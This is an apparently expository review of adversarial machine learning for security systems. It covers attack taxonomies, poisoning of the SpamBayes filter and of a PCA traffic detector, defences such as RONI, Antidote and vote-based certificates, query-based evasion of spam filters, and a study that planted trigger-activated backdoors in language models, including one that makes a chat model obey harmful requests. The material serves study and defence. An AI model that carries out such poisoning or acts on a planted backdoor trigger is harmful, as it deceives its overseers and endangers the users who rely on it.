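# Unsolved problems in adversarial learning for security systems

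## What adversarial learning is, and the questions its first decade left open

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learners that have an opponent. A learner is any system that makes decisions using a model fitted to data. Spam filters learn from mail that people have marked as spam or as wanted. Malware scanners learn from collections of harmless and harmful programs, intrusion detectors from network traffic, and phishing detectors from web pages. In each case, someone gains by getting past the learner, and will study it and change what they send. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, compare this to chess, where a player needs a strategy and must also anticipate the opponent's reply.

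Learning methods usually assume stationarity, meaning that the data a model is used on follow the same distribution as its training data. This is rarely quite true. Shopping habits and language change, for example, and researchers have long worked on this problem of concept drift, which makes old training data misleading. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for handling drift let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier itself, as it does when an opponent is trying to evade it. Simple statistical spam filters were quite successful at first, as Dalvi and colleagues recount. Spammers then began to insert innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and when engineers modified the filters to catch this, the spammers moved on to new tricks.

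Harmless items also vastly outnumber malicious ones in security data, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged). Suppose a scanner receives 10 million harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones a day, and catches every malicious file, a detection rate of 100%. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also raises 100,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real. If the rate is 0.01%, it raises 1,000 false alarms, as many as real ones, and a team of analysts might cope.

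Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) warn in *The security of machine learning* that changes which make an algorithm more robust against worst-case attacks will generally make it less effective on average. By the same arithmetic, a defence that raised the scanner's false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.1% would barely change its accuracy but would add 9,000 false alarms every day.

### The first models of an opponent

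In *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of adversarial learning, Biggio and Roli date the field's start to 2004, correcting a common belief that it began in 2014, after researchers showed that imperceptible changes to an image could fool deep neural networks. Some of the theory dates back to 1993, when Kearns and Li studied a learner whose opponent controls part of the training set. They proved that in general the learner cannot guarantee an error rate below ε once the opponent's share reaches ε/(1+ε). For a target error of 10%, that share is about 9%.

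In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues added an opponent who weighs costs against gains. They treated spam filtering as a game between this adversary and a classifier, which has costs and gains of its own. Their classifier was naive Bayes, which adds log[P(x | spam) / P(x | wanted mail)] for each word x and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. Suppose a message's sum is 3 units above the threshold. Adding an innocent word lowers the sum by 1 and costs the spammer 1. Deleting the product's name lowers it by 4 but costs 10, because the advertisement then sells very little. The spammer therefore adds three words if a delivered message is worth more than 3, and otherwise doesn't change the message.

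The classifier can also run this calculation and adjust its decisions to account for the expected changes to messages. In the spam experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, such a filter did much better than an ordinary one. But they had to assume that each side knows the other's parameters, and they looked mainly at a single move by each player because computing a full equilibrium is generally intractable.

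In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) argued that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has perfect knowledge of a filter. Real attackers learn about a filter from prior knowledge, observation and experiment, so they modelled an attacker who can send test messages and see the verdicts, and asked how many messages the attacker would need. They conceded that solving a spammer's problems may seem counterproductive, but defended the work as the only way to fix the weaknesses later.

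Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley then put the question more broadly in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). The paper offered a classification of attacks, a set of defences it called speculative, and an exact solution of one small model. The model is an outlier detector that draws a ball of fixed radius R around the average of its training points, accepts whatever falls inside as normal, and retrains on what it has accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept a point well outside the ball keeps submitting points at the edge, on the side facing that target. If the average rests on n points, one more point at the edge moves it by R/(n+1), so the total shift grows only logarithmically with the number of points. Starting from N honest points, moving the ball by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points. With 1,000 honest points, a shift of one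 radius takes about 1,700 attack points and a shift of three radii about 19,000.

The detector is a toy, as Barreno and colleagues acknowledge, and their attacker implausibly has full knowledge of it and controls every new point. Still, the result quantified an attacker's effort, and much of the later work is an attempt to do the same for systems that people use.

### A taxonomy of attacks

The Berkeley classification sorts attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. Influence separates attackers who can add or alter training data from those who can only send inputs to a finished model. The Berkeley papers call these attacks "causative" and "exploratory", but Biggio and Roli note that "poisoning" and "evasion" are the more common names. "Evasion" is slightly narrower than "exploratory", since an attacker can do more to a finished model than slip past it. An attack violates integrity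 if it gets harmful items through, and availability if it causes errors that make the system unusable, typically by blocking legitimate items. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner. Specificity is a spectrum from targeted attacks, on one or a few items, to indiscriminate ones.

The table's integrity and availability examples follow Barreno and colleagues' hypothetical attacks on a spam filter. The privacy column applies a later category to the same filter.

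| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, targeted | Send innocent mail built from the words of one planned spam, so that the filter learns to pass it | Teach the filter to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid | Plant mail that makes the filter's later answers show whether it trained on one person's message |
| Poisoning, indiscriminate | Do this for a campaign with many variants, any of which will serve | Put everyday words into spam, so that the filter learns to block normal mail | Plant mail that makes the answers leak more about everyone's messages |
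| Finished model, targeted | Reword one chosen spam until it passes | Forge one person's address as the sender of a spam run, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox | Query the filter to find out whether it trained on a particular message |
| Finished model, indiscriminate | Try many campaigns and keep whichever passes | Do this to any of several inboxes in an organisation | Query the filter to recover any private text from its training mail |

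Barreno and colleagues illustrate the top left cell with a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" An attacker can rearrange it into the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words appear cannot distinguish the two. If it trains on the harmless version as wanted mail, the pitch is more likely to get through later. The attacker must make sure the filter retrains before the campaign starts. Words that strongly indicate spam are also harder to make look harmless this way.

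Attacks are spread very unevenly across the cells. Huang and colleagues observed in 2011 that the attacks spammers were known to use against deployed filters tended to be evasion attacks on integrity. The Berkeley group put more of its effort into poisoning, including an attack that made the open-source filter SpamBayes block wanted mail. Attacks on the availability of a trained model were rare in the literature, at least against the learning component. Barreno and colleagues suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence the training data has easier ways to do it.

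The current taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, AI 100-2, keeps integrity, availability and privacy as the attacker's objectives. For generative models it adds misuse, where the attacker bypasses the restrictions on what a model will produce.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, the claim that a detector is secure has no definite meaning. Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four, so this setting is used for worst-case tests. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the data or the parameters, and can gather similar data to train a surrogate model on which to prepare attacks. A black-box attacker can only send inputs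 and see outputs, which may be verdicts or numerical scores.

Biggio and Roli think that "black-box" often overstates the attacker's ignorance. Someone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for, and so has a fair idea of what data it was trained on. The attacker also needs to know roughly what kind of feature matters. If the detector classifies programs by how they behave when run, adding code that never runs won't affect the classification.

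Researchers usually describe an attacker's capability with a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. They mostly measure the change with a norm, which turns a list of differences into one number. For example, if an attacker alters three features by 3, 0 and 4, the Euclidean norm of the change is 5.

- The ℓ0 norm (strictly a count) is the number of features changed, here 2.
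- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, here 7.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 9 + 16, here 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4.

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. A budget of ε in a given norm allows any altered input within distance ε of the original, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within that budget. The choice of budget can change which of two classifiers scores higher. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because the classifier that is more accurate on clean data may lose accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger.

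Norms suit images, where a small change to every pixel leaves the picture looking the same, but they are less suited to email and programs. Lowd and Meek gave each feature its own weight, so that removing the product's name could hurt a spammer more than removing some other word. Malware has to keep working after it is changed, and no distance expresses that constraint.

### The open questions

The Berkeley researchers repeatedly wrote down the questions they could not answer. Barreno and colleagues ended the 2006 paper with five areas for research: how much secrecy matters, whether learners can avoid arms races, how to measure the effect of attacks, whether anyone can prove security, and when the side effects of an attack reveal it. Two years later, Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008) devoted a whole paper to such questions, *Open problems in the security of learning*. *Classifier Evasion*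 (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) posed ten numbered questions about attackers who probe a classifier. All ten reappear, nearly word for word, among the nineteen that close Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). A few of the nineteen are mathematical problems that a single proof could settle, and others are engineering programmes with no obvious end.

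Nelson had hardened a detector of unusual network traffic against poisoned data by using robust statistics, methods that limit the influence of a minority of bad data points. Under the attacks Nelson tried, the performance of the hardened detector, Antidote, fell less sharply than the original's. The open questions are what the worst possible poisoning attack against Antidote would be, and which strategies the attacker and defender would settle on if both played well. Nelson also regretted that so few learning systems used robust statistics, although the theory includes measures of how much contamination a method can tolerate.

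Close to half of the questions on the thesis list concern how many queries, or test messages, an attacker needs to find a near-optimal evasion. They include which kinds of classifier can be evaded with how many queries, and what changes if the filter returns a score or answers partly at random. Nelson doubted that the formal version of this problem matched a spammer's situation. A filter may use hundreds of thousands of words as features, so even one query per feature is too many, and a spammer needs only an acceptable message, not a near-optimal one. The list therefore also includes how much an attacker gains from a fixed number of queries, and whether a defender can notice the probing and "effectively mislead a probing attack by falsely answering suspected queries". That could backfire if the defender mistakes ordinary users for attackers and gives them false answers.

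Nelson was sceptical of secrecy as a defence, even though it looks easy. The open question is which parts of a learning system a defender can keep secret, and whether doing so adds security. Hiding the training data may achieve little, because an attacker with a similar data set can train a similar model. Nelson and colleagues separately ask what the attacker's own classifier can reveal about the real one. Hiding the algorithm is not obviously better, since only a few are in wide use and fewer still suit a given task. Settings and parameters are easier to conceal, but an attacker may infer them by querying the system, or succeed without them.

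Another group of questions concerns how features correspond to real objects. In theory, an attacker can choose any list of numbers and ask for its label, but a spammer has to send an actual email. Many emails can have the same word counts, because the counts ignore word order, and some lists match no email, since a word can't appear 1.7 times. Similarly, if the features are x and x², no input yields the pair (1, 7). How can an attacker work backwards from the desired features to a real object, and how should they choose queries if they can only get near the point they want? Researchers now describe this as the step from feature space, the numbers a detector computes, to problem space, the real objects themselves, such as programs that must still run.

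Deployed detectors also retrain, so the attacker's probes may end up in the training data. Nelson and colleagues ask whether such a learner converges to the true boundary, and how fast, or whether the attacker can "deceive the learner and evade it simultaneously". Labelling everything the attacker sends as malicious does not solve this, because some probes are harmless. A filter that learns to block those will also block legitimate items like them, which is a successful attack on availability.

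Game-theoretic defences like the 2004 classifier of Dalvi and colleagues need to know the attacker's costs. Nelson asks how a practitioner could specify those costs accurately, how much worse the defence performs if they are wrong, and whether the learner could infer them from its own mistakes. The 2004 classifier also assumes a rational attacker, so it treats certain suspicious items as harmless because a rational spammer would have disguised them. A spammer who disguises nothing can therefore get through. How far do such classifiers depend on the attacker's rationality, and can anyone build one that depends on it less?

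One open question is how to design a set of learners "so that their aggregate is resilient to attacks", even if an attacker could beat each of them alone. Nelson suggests using different features and algorithms, so that the learners share fewer weaknesses, and adding new learners as new threats appear. Another question concerns insiders, on whom Nelson knew of no research in adversarial learning. An insider can put data points directly into the training set without constructing a real email, change labels, and bypass the checks meant to screen out poisoned data. An insider with full control could wreck the system but would be easy to identify, and Nelson thought the covert insider was the more interesting case.

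As early as 2006, Barreno and colleagues wanted a provable bound on how much information a learner leaks to someone probing it, and hence on how well an attacker could reconstruct it. They also explained that testing an algorithm against one type of attack is not enough, because adversaries will devise others that the test did not represent. Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013), in *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, the manifesto of a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science, found that research on learning with provable robustness had so far been limited, and singled out formal methods with such guarantees as an open problem. The workshop also raised more practical concerns. According to Dagstuhl's summary of the meeting, also titled *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, participants kept returning to a reluctance to use machine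 learning in security at all. They wanted methods that human operators could interpret and guide, a proper definition of what security means for a learner, and benchmarks to test it.

Progress on the list has been slow. In 2010 Nelson wrote that research "has only begun to address" the obstacles. *Adversarial Machine Learning Challenges* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), the final chapter of the textbook that grew out of the Berkeley work, repeated the phrase and added another list of open problems. At another Dagstuhl seminar in 2022, researchers discussed which attacks were most likely to occur in practice and whether machine learning can be secure in all settings.

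## SpamBayes and the problem of poisoned training data

By 2010, people had downloaded the open-source spam filter SpamBayes more than 700,000 times. BogoFilter, SpamAssassin and the Thunderbird mail program used the same learning method. Nelson chose SpamBayes as a test case for poisoning training data.

SpamBayes scores each word as s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A score near 0 points to legitimate mail and a score near 1 to spam. Suppose a word appears in 50 of 1,000 legitimate messages (5%) and 5 of 1,000 spam messages (0.5%). Its score is 0.5/(0.5 + 5), or 0.09. An attacker then sends 100 messages containing the word, and the user files them as spam. The word now appears in 105 of 1,100 spam messages (9.55%) and still in 5% of legitimate messages. Its score rises to 9.55/(9.55 + 5), or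 0.66, so it now counts as evidence of spam.

SpamBayes also pulls each score slightly towards 0.5, as if the word had appeared in one extra message of uncertain type. This hardly affects the word above, but a word that appeared in one legitimate message and no spam scores 0.25 instead of 0. After the same attack, that word would score 0.98. Rare words, such as the names of people and products, are therefore the easiest to corrupt.

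The filter classifies a message using up to 150 of the message's words, choosing those with the most extreme scores and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with a statistical test that treats the words as independent, which gives a number from 0 to 1. By default, the filter marks a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. Nelson considers a legitimate message marked unsure nearly as bad as one marked spam, because the user has to look for it either way.

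### Attacks that arrive as ordinary spam

Because SpamBayes scores each word separately, an attacker can raise the scores of thousands of words by putting them in one message. In Nelson's main experiments, the attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and the user files every attack message as spam. Careful labelling doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack messages really are spam.

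In a dictionary attack, the spammer tries to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that the user turns it off. The ideal attack message would contain every possible word. Nelson simulated this ideal attack and also tried three practical word lists: the dictionary of the spell checker Aspell, and the 90,000 and 25,000 most frequent words in posts from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. The inbox held 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on emails from the energy company Enron.

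| Attack | Contents of the attack messages | Effect with about 1% of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal dictionary | Every possible word | Filter misclassifies 96% of legitimate mail |
| Usenet, long list | 90,000 common words | 37% of legitimate mail |
| Usenet, short list | 25,000 common words | 19% of legitimate mail |
| Aspell | 98,568 dictionary words | 18% of legitimate mail |
| Focused | Half the words of one expected message | Filter marks that message as spam or unsure over 90% of the time |
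| Pseudospam | Harmless text under the spammer's usual headers | Over 80% of the spammer's later messages escape the spam label |

The short Usenet list did slightly better than a dictionary four times its length because it includes the slang and misspellings that people use in real mail. But "1% of the training data" understates the size of these attacks. At 2% of the messages, the short-list attack contained 1.8 times as many words as the original inbox. A defender could exclude very long messages from training, but the attacker could then split the list across more messages.

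The focused attack needs far fewer words. To block a rival's bid, a company might send the buyer spam that contains the names of the rival, its products and its employees. The pseudospam attack instead trains the filter to accept spam. The spammer sends text from a newspaper or book, hoping that the user files it as wanted mail or leaves it in the inbox. The filter then treats the spammer's headers as a sign of legitimate mail. Nelson found this scenario less convincing because it depends on the user applying the wrong label.

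Some of Nelson's colleagues had received messages that consisted of strings of rare words and advertised nothing. Nelson thought these might be poisoning attacks, but far too few arrived to poison a large commercial filter such as Gmail's.

### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson's main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), removes harmful examples before training, an approach called data sanitization. To test a new message, the defender trains one filter on 100 messages from the existing training set and another on the same messages plus the new one. Both filters then classify 100 other messages whose labels the defender knows. After repeating this with three different samples, the defender discards the new message if it reduces accuracy much more than ordinary messages do.

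RONI caught every dictionary message. In inboxes of about 1,000 messages, the filter recognised fewer than 5% of legitimate messages after the optimal attack, but 95% when RONI was used. Without RONI or an attack, the figure was about 98%, so the defence lowers accuracy by a few points even when nobody is attacking. The defender must also train several filters for every message. RONI may also slow down learning, because it can reject a new kind of spam that looks too unlike the old kind.

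RONI did much worse against focused attacks. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, it removed only 25% of the attack messages, and the filter still marked the target as spam or unsure 79% of the time. RONI can detect an attack only if it harms the classification of the messages RONI tests on, and a focused attack targets one future message that probably resembles none of them.

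RONI also threw out about 3% of honest messages when no attack was under way, and the filter then recognised 87% of spam instead of 80%. Some honest messages had apparently been harming the filter in much the same way as poison, so a defence based only on harm can't separate the two.

### Robust statistics and the network detector

Nelson's second case was a detector of unusual traffic on a backbone network, which carries data between cities. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions describe most of it, and four were enough on Abilene, an American research network. The detector subtracts the part of each new measurement that lies along these directions and raises an alarm if the remainder is large. A denial-of-service attack, which floods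 a victim with traffic, normally leaves a large remainder.

An attacker can prepare for such a flood by sending junk traffic, or chaff, along the same route while the detector is collecting training data. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more, which tilts one of PCA's directions towards the route. The later flood then looks like normal variation. Before any poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. Chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased this to 28% if the attacker could see only the traffic entering at one point, and to 38% if the attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Nelson acknowledges that the second attacker is unrealistic, but the result shows how far this kind of poisoning could go.

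More patient attackers can add a little more chaff each week. In simulated traffic, weekly increases of 5% brought the miss rate to 50% after three weeks, because the detector retrained on the traffic it had accepted the week before.

PCA is easy to mislead because it measures spread by variance, which squares each point's distance from the mean and so gives extreme points disproportionate weight. Antidote, the hardened version, instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For the numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the median is 12, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and their median is 1. If an attacker replaces 14 with 14,000, the mean jumps from 12 to about 2,809, but the median and the median absolute deviation don't change.

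Statisticians measure an estimator's resistance to poisoned data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to push the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single bad point is enough however large the data set. The median and the median absolute deviation have a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible.

Antidote missed about half as many floods as the original detector at any given level of chaff, and performed almost as well on clean traffic. Against the patient attacker who added 1% or 2% a week, its miss rate was below 20% after ten weeks. When the chaff grew faster, Antidote began to discard it, and the attack became less effective.

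But a high breakdown point only rules out unlimited damage. An attacker who wants to hide one flood only has to tilt the model slightly in the right direction, and the miss rate did rise under poisoning. The most sophisticated chaff in these tests was designed to fool ordinary PCA and was the least effective kind against Antidote. This suggests that an attack designed for Antidote might do considerably better.

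### Certificates from many small models

A certificate would prove that no attack within a stated budget can change the model's answer on a given input. For poisoning, the budget is usually the number of training examples the attacker may add or remove, whereas for evasion it limits changes to the input itself.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a certificate for general poisoning that works with deep neural networks. The method divides the training data into k separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. It assigns each example to a part using a number computed from that example alone, so an attacker who adds or removes one example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

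Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 35 vote for "dog", 14 for "cat" and one for "horse". Ten poisoned examples can at worst turn ten votes for "dog" into votes for "cat", and "dog" still wins by 25 to 24. The certificate for this photograph is ten, which is half the vote gap between the top two classes, rounded down. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another.

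This method's weakness is that each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. With 50 models, the vote was right 70% of the time, and at least half of the test images had a correct answer with a certificate of at least nine images, or 0.018% of the training set. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the corresponding certificate to five. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 45%, so the method could not certify correct answers for half the images.

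Handwritten digits are much easier. An ensemble of 3,000 models classified them with 93% accuracy, although a typical model in the ensemble was right only about half the time. The median certificate covered 509 changes to the 60,000 training images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the certificates by reusing each training example in several models. Voting also protects against backdoors, which are poisoned behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this protection holds only if the trigger would fail against models trained without poisoned data.

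Other researchers certify the training process itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the model's architecture, its starting parameters, the data and the training settings, and suggests combining its guarantees with voting methods. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers standard training with no special defence built in. It treats the attack as an optimisation problem and solves it exactly, so it certifies a model if and only if no attack within the budget succeeds. According to the paper, earlier defences based on detecting poisoned inputs tend to be specific to one attack or model. However, the time needed to solve such optimisation problems exactly can grow exponentially with their size.

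### Backdoors in language models

Language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would mean about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and the number would rise as models grew.

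Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

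The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and extra clean text did little to weaken the attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Without the trigger, the chat model still refused. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but how quickly it faded depended on how the poison had been mixed in, and the researchers could not explain why. Gibberish and a change of language are also simple behaviours,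 chosen partly because they are easy to measure during training, so the results do not show that every harmful behaviour can be planted with as little poison.

Backdoors are especially hard for a defence like RONI to detect, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally on any test that lacks the trigger. Certificates don't require guessing the trigger, but voting would be very demanding here. With k models, the certificate can cover at most k/2 inserted documents, so protecting one answer against 250 of them would take at least 500 language models, each trained on a small fraction of the text.

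*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends robustness certificates from single labels to generated text. It certifies AI agents' tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software, with 0.5% of the data poisoned. In another test, it certified stretches of at least 20 tokens against nine poisoned examples in more than 90% of cases.

Even counting poisoned examples is difficult at this scale. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that similar or identical text can appear in many places in a web-scale training set, with no clear boundaries between data points. A certificate against nine poisoned examples means little unless the defender can define one example. They compare six research areas on seven criteria, from defining success to reproducing results, and mark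 only poisoning and backdoors as difficult on all seven.

### Poison that looks exactly like honest data

No detector can identify every poisoning attack from the training data alone. Suppose two companies receive the same mail, but the first wants the messages from one supplier, which make up 0.1% of the total, and the second considers them spam. An attacker who relabels those messages as spam in the first company's training set produces exactly the data that the second company would have collected without an attack.

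Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) prove a general version of this in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Suppose the probabilities that two possible sources of data assign to any event differ by at most δ. An attacker can then make one source look exactly like the other by altering, on average, a share δ of the examples. They also prove that reliably telling the two sources apart takes at least about 1/δ clean examples. For the two companies, that is about 1,000 messages, since a smaller sample would often include none from the supplier.

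From this they conjecture that if even the best learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simplified tasks, including one in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution, but not in general. If the conjecture is true, voting methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the voting models learn as efficiently as possible.

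The limit is about 1/n of the training set, where n is the number of clean examples needed to learn the pattern. A learner could therefore tolerate the 1% poisoning that crippled SpamBayes only for patterns it can learn from roughly 100 clean examples, up to a constant factor. Frequent kinds of spam might meet this condition, but one supplier's messages would not. Better learning raises the robustness that can be certified. Wang and colleagues added altered copies of the training images, which doubled the certified robustness of voting on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, without losing accuracy. The CIFAR-10 guarantee is still far below 1%, and nobody has a general way to provide a guarantee at that rate while keeping a detector accurate enough to be useful.

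### Insiders and control of the labels

If an attack cannot always be detected from the training data, it matters who could write that data. Barreno and colleagues note that when people carefully label training data by hand, it is sometimes safe to assume that an attacker cannot choose the labels. The dictionary attack works under that restriction, but the pseudospam attack is much more effective without it. When users file the pseudospam as wanted mail, most of the spammer's later messages are not labeled as spam. When users correctly file it as spam, the main effect is that the filter misses somewhat more ordinary spam, up to nearly 15%.

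An insider who can change labels does not have to fool the user. Nelson also points out that insiders can more easily carry out focused attacks, since they may know what a future message will contain.

Some insiders, such as contractors who label images, may be able to change the labels but not the images. Levine and Feizi designed a second method for this case, in which every model trains on all the images but uses the labels for only its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89% accuracy, and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels, compared with nine added or removed images under the general method. When the task was only to distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 7, the method certified every image it classified correctly against changes to 5,952 of 13,007 labels. The images alone nearly separate those two digits, so the models need very few labels and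 the certificate is large, as the conjecture of Wang and colleagues would predict.

These certificates fail if the same insider can also alter or add images. They also don't identify the culprit, which was part of Nelson's original question about insiders. Companies that build language models face a similar risk because they often collect fine-tuning data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues warn that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, but say the feasibility of such an attack is less well studied than poisoning through the public web.

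## How many queries it takes to evade a spam filter

A spammer can open an account with a webmail service, send test messages to it, and see which ones land in the spam folder. The spammer can keep testing until some small change gets an advertisement through. Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many of these queries that takes. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended their work to a much wider range of filters and called the problem near-optimal evasion.

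In this model, a message is a list of D numbers, such as word counts, and the filter either blocks it or passes it. The spammer knows the filter's family but not its settings. Each message has a cost based on how it differs from the one that would sell best. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that passes. The spammer accepts a passing message whose cost is at most 1 + ε times this minimum, so ε = 0.1 means within 10%. A family of filters is efficiently searchable if the spammer can always find such a message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with D and L. Here L is the number of halving steps that a one-dimensional search needs to reach the required precision.

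### A worked example

Suppose a filter counts three words, gives them weights of 4, 1 and 2, and blocks any message that scores above 10. The spammer's message contains the words 3, 2 and 1 times, so it scores 12 + 2 + 2 = 16 and has to lose 6 points. If the spammer wants to keep the total change in the counts as small as possible, the best solution is to lower the first count by 1.5. Changing only the third count would take a reduction of 3, and changing only the second would take a reduction of 6. The model allows fractional and negative counts.

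If the change is measured by Euclidean distance instead, spreading it over all three words in proportion to their weights makes it smaller. The counts then fall by about 1.14, 0.29 and 0.57, and the distance is 6/√(4² + 1² + 2²), or about 1.31.

The spammer doesn't know the weights, but can find the first solution by changing one word count at a time. There are six directions to try, since each count can go up or down. Suppose the spammer knows that the smallest change that gets past the filter is between 1 and 4. The search starts at the geometric mean of these bounds, which is 2. Lowering the first count by 2 gives a score of 8, so the message passes and the minimum is at most 2. The next change to try is √(1 × 2), or 1.41. The filter blocks all six messages with a change of this size, so the minimum is at least 1.41. Lowering the first count by 1.68 works, and so does lowering it by 1.54.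 After nine queries, the spammer has a message that passes with a change of 1.54 and knows that this is within 10% of the minimum.

Six blocked messages can rule out every lower-cost message because the region this filter blocks is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Any change with a total cost of 1.41 is a weighted average of the six single-word changes, so if the filter blocks all six, it must block that change too.

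The spammer can also find the Euclidean solution by lowering each word's count separately until the message passes, which happens at distances of 1.5, 6 and 3. The weights are inversely proportional to these distances, so their ratio is 4 to 1 to 2, and the spammer can calculate the solution from there. Lowd and Meek attack linear filters similarly. They first estimate the weights, then change the feature with the most weight relative to the penalty for changing it.

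### What the theorems establish

Nelson and colleagues studied every classifier whose blocked or passing region is convex. In a linear filter, both regions are convex. An outlier detector that accepts any point inside a ball has a convex passing region.

When the blocked region is convex and costs add up, the search in the example takes at most 2D queries at each of L steps. Nelson and colleagues improved on this by searching several steps along one direction before checking the others, which takes on the order of L + √L·D queries. They also proved that no method can always succeed with fewer than D queries, or fewer than L. With D or fewer, the blocked test messages cannot surround the spammer's original message, so a different filter could have given all the same answers but pass a message at a much lower cost. The limit of L holds because, in the worst case, each yes-or-no answer at most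 halves the remaining uncertainty.

A convex passing region is harder to search, because the passing message closest to the original may differ from it in many features at once. For this case Nelson and colleagues used a randomised method by Bertsimas and Vempala, which repeatedly samples points from the passing region by random walk and cuts away a part that cannot contain a closer message. The number of queries grows as D⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. That counts as efficient in theory, but for 100 features it is around 10 billion queries.

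The method for convex passing regions also works for Euclidean cost. For convex blocked regions, however, Euclidean cost can make the search intractable. Six blocked points at equal distances along three axes form an octahedron, and the largest ball that fits inside has a radius of only 58% of that distance. With D features the figure is 1/√D, or 1% for 10,000 features. To rule out cheaper changes in between, the spammer has to cover the whole sphere with test points. Nelson and colleagues proved that in the worst case this takes at least

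[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries. To get within 10% of the minimum, that is about 7 million queries for 20 features and about 10³⁷ for 100. A spammer who would accept √D times the minimum can still manage with the single-feature directions. And a spammer who knows that the filter is linear can avoid the problem altogether by working out the weights.

Reverse engineering the filter, meaning learning its whole boundary, can also take exponentially many queries when the region is convex. Evasion is easier because the spammer needs only one message that passes the filter and is close to the intended spam, and doesn't have to learn the rest of the boundary. In the nine-query search above, the spammer never learned the second and third weights.

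### Tests on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which fits the boundary between the classes more directly. The filters' features recorded only whether a word was present. With such features, deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient method is likely to exist. But Lowd and Meek proved that if all changes count equally, an attacker can efficiently find a version of the spam that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from a legitimate message and brings it closer to the spam step by step, undoing one difference or replacing two differences with one, as long as the message still passes.

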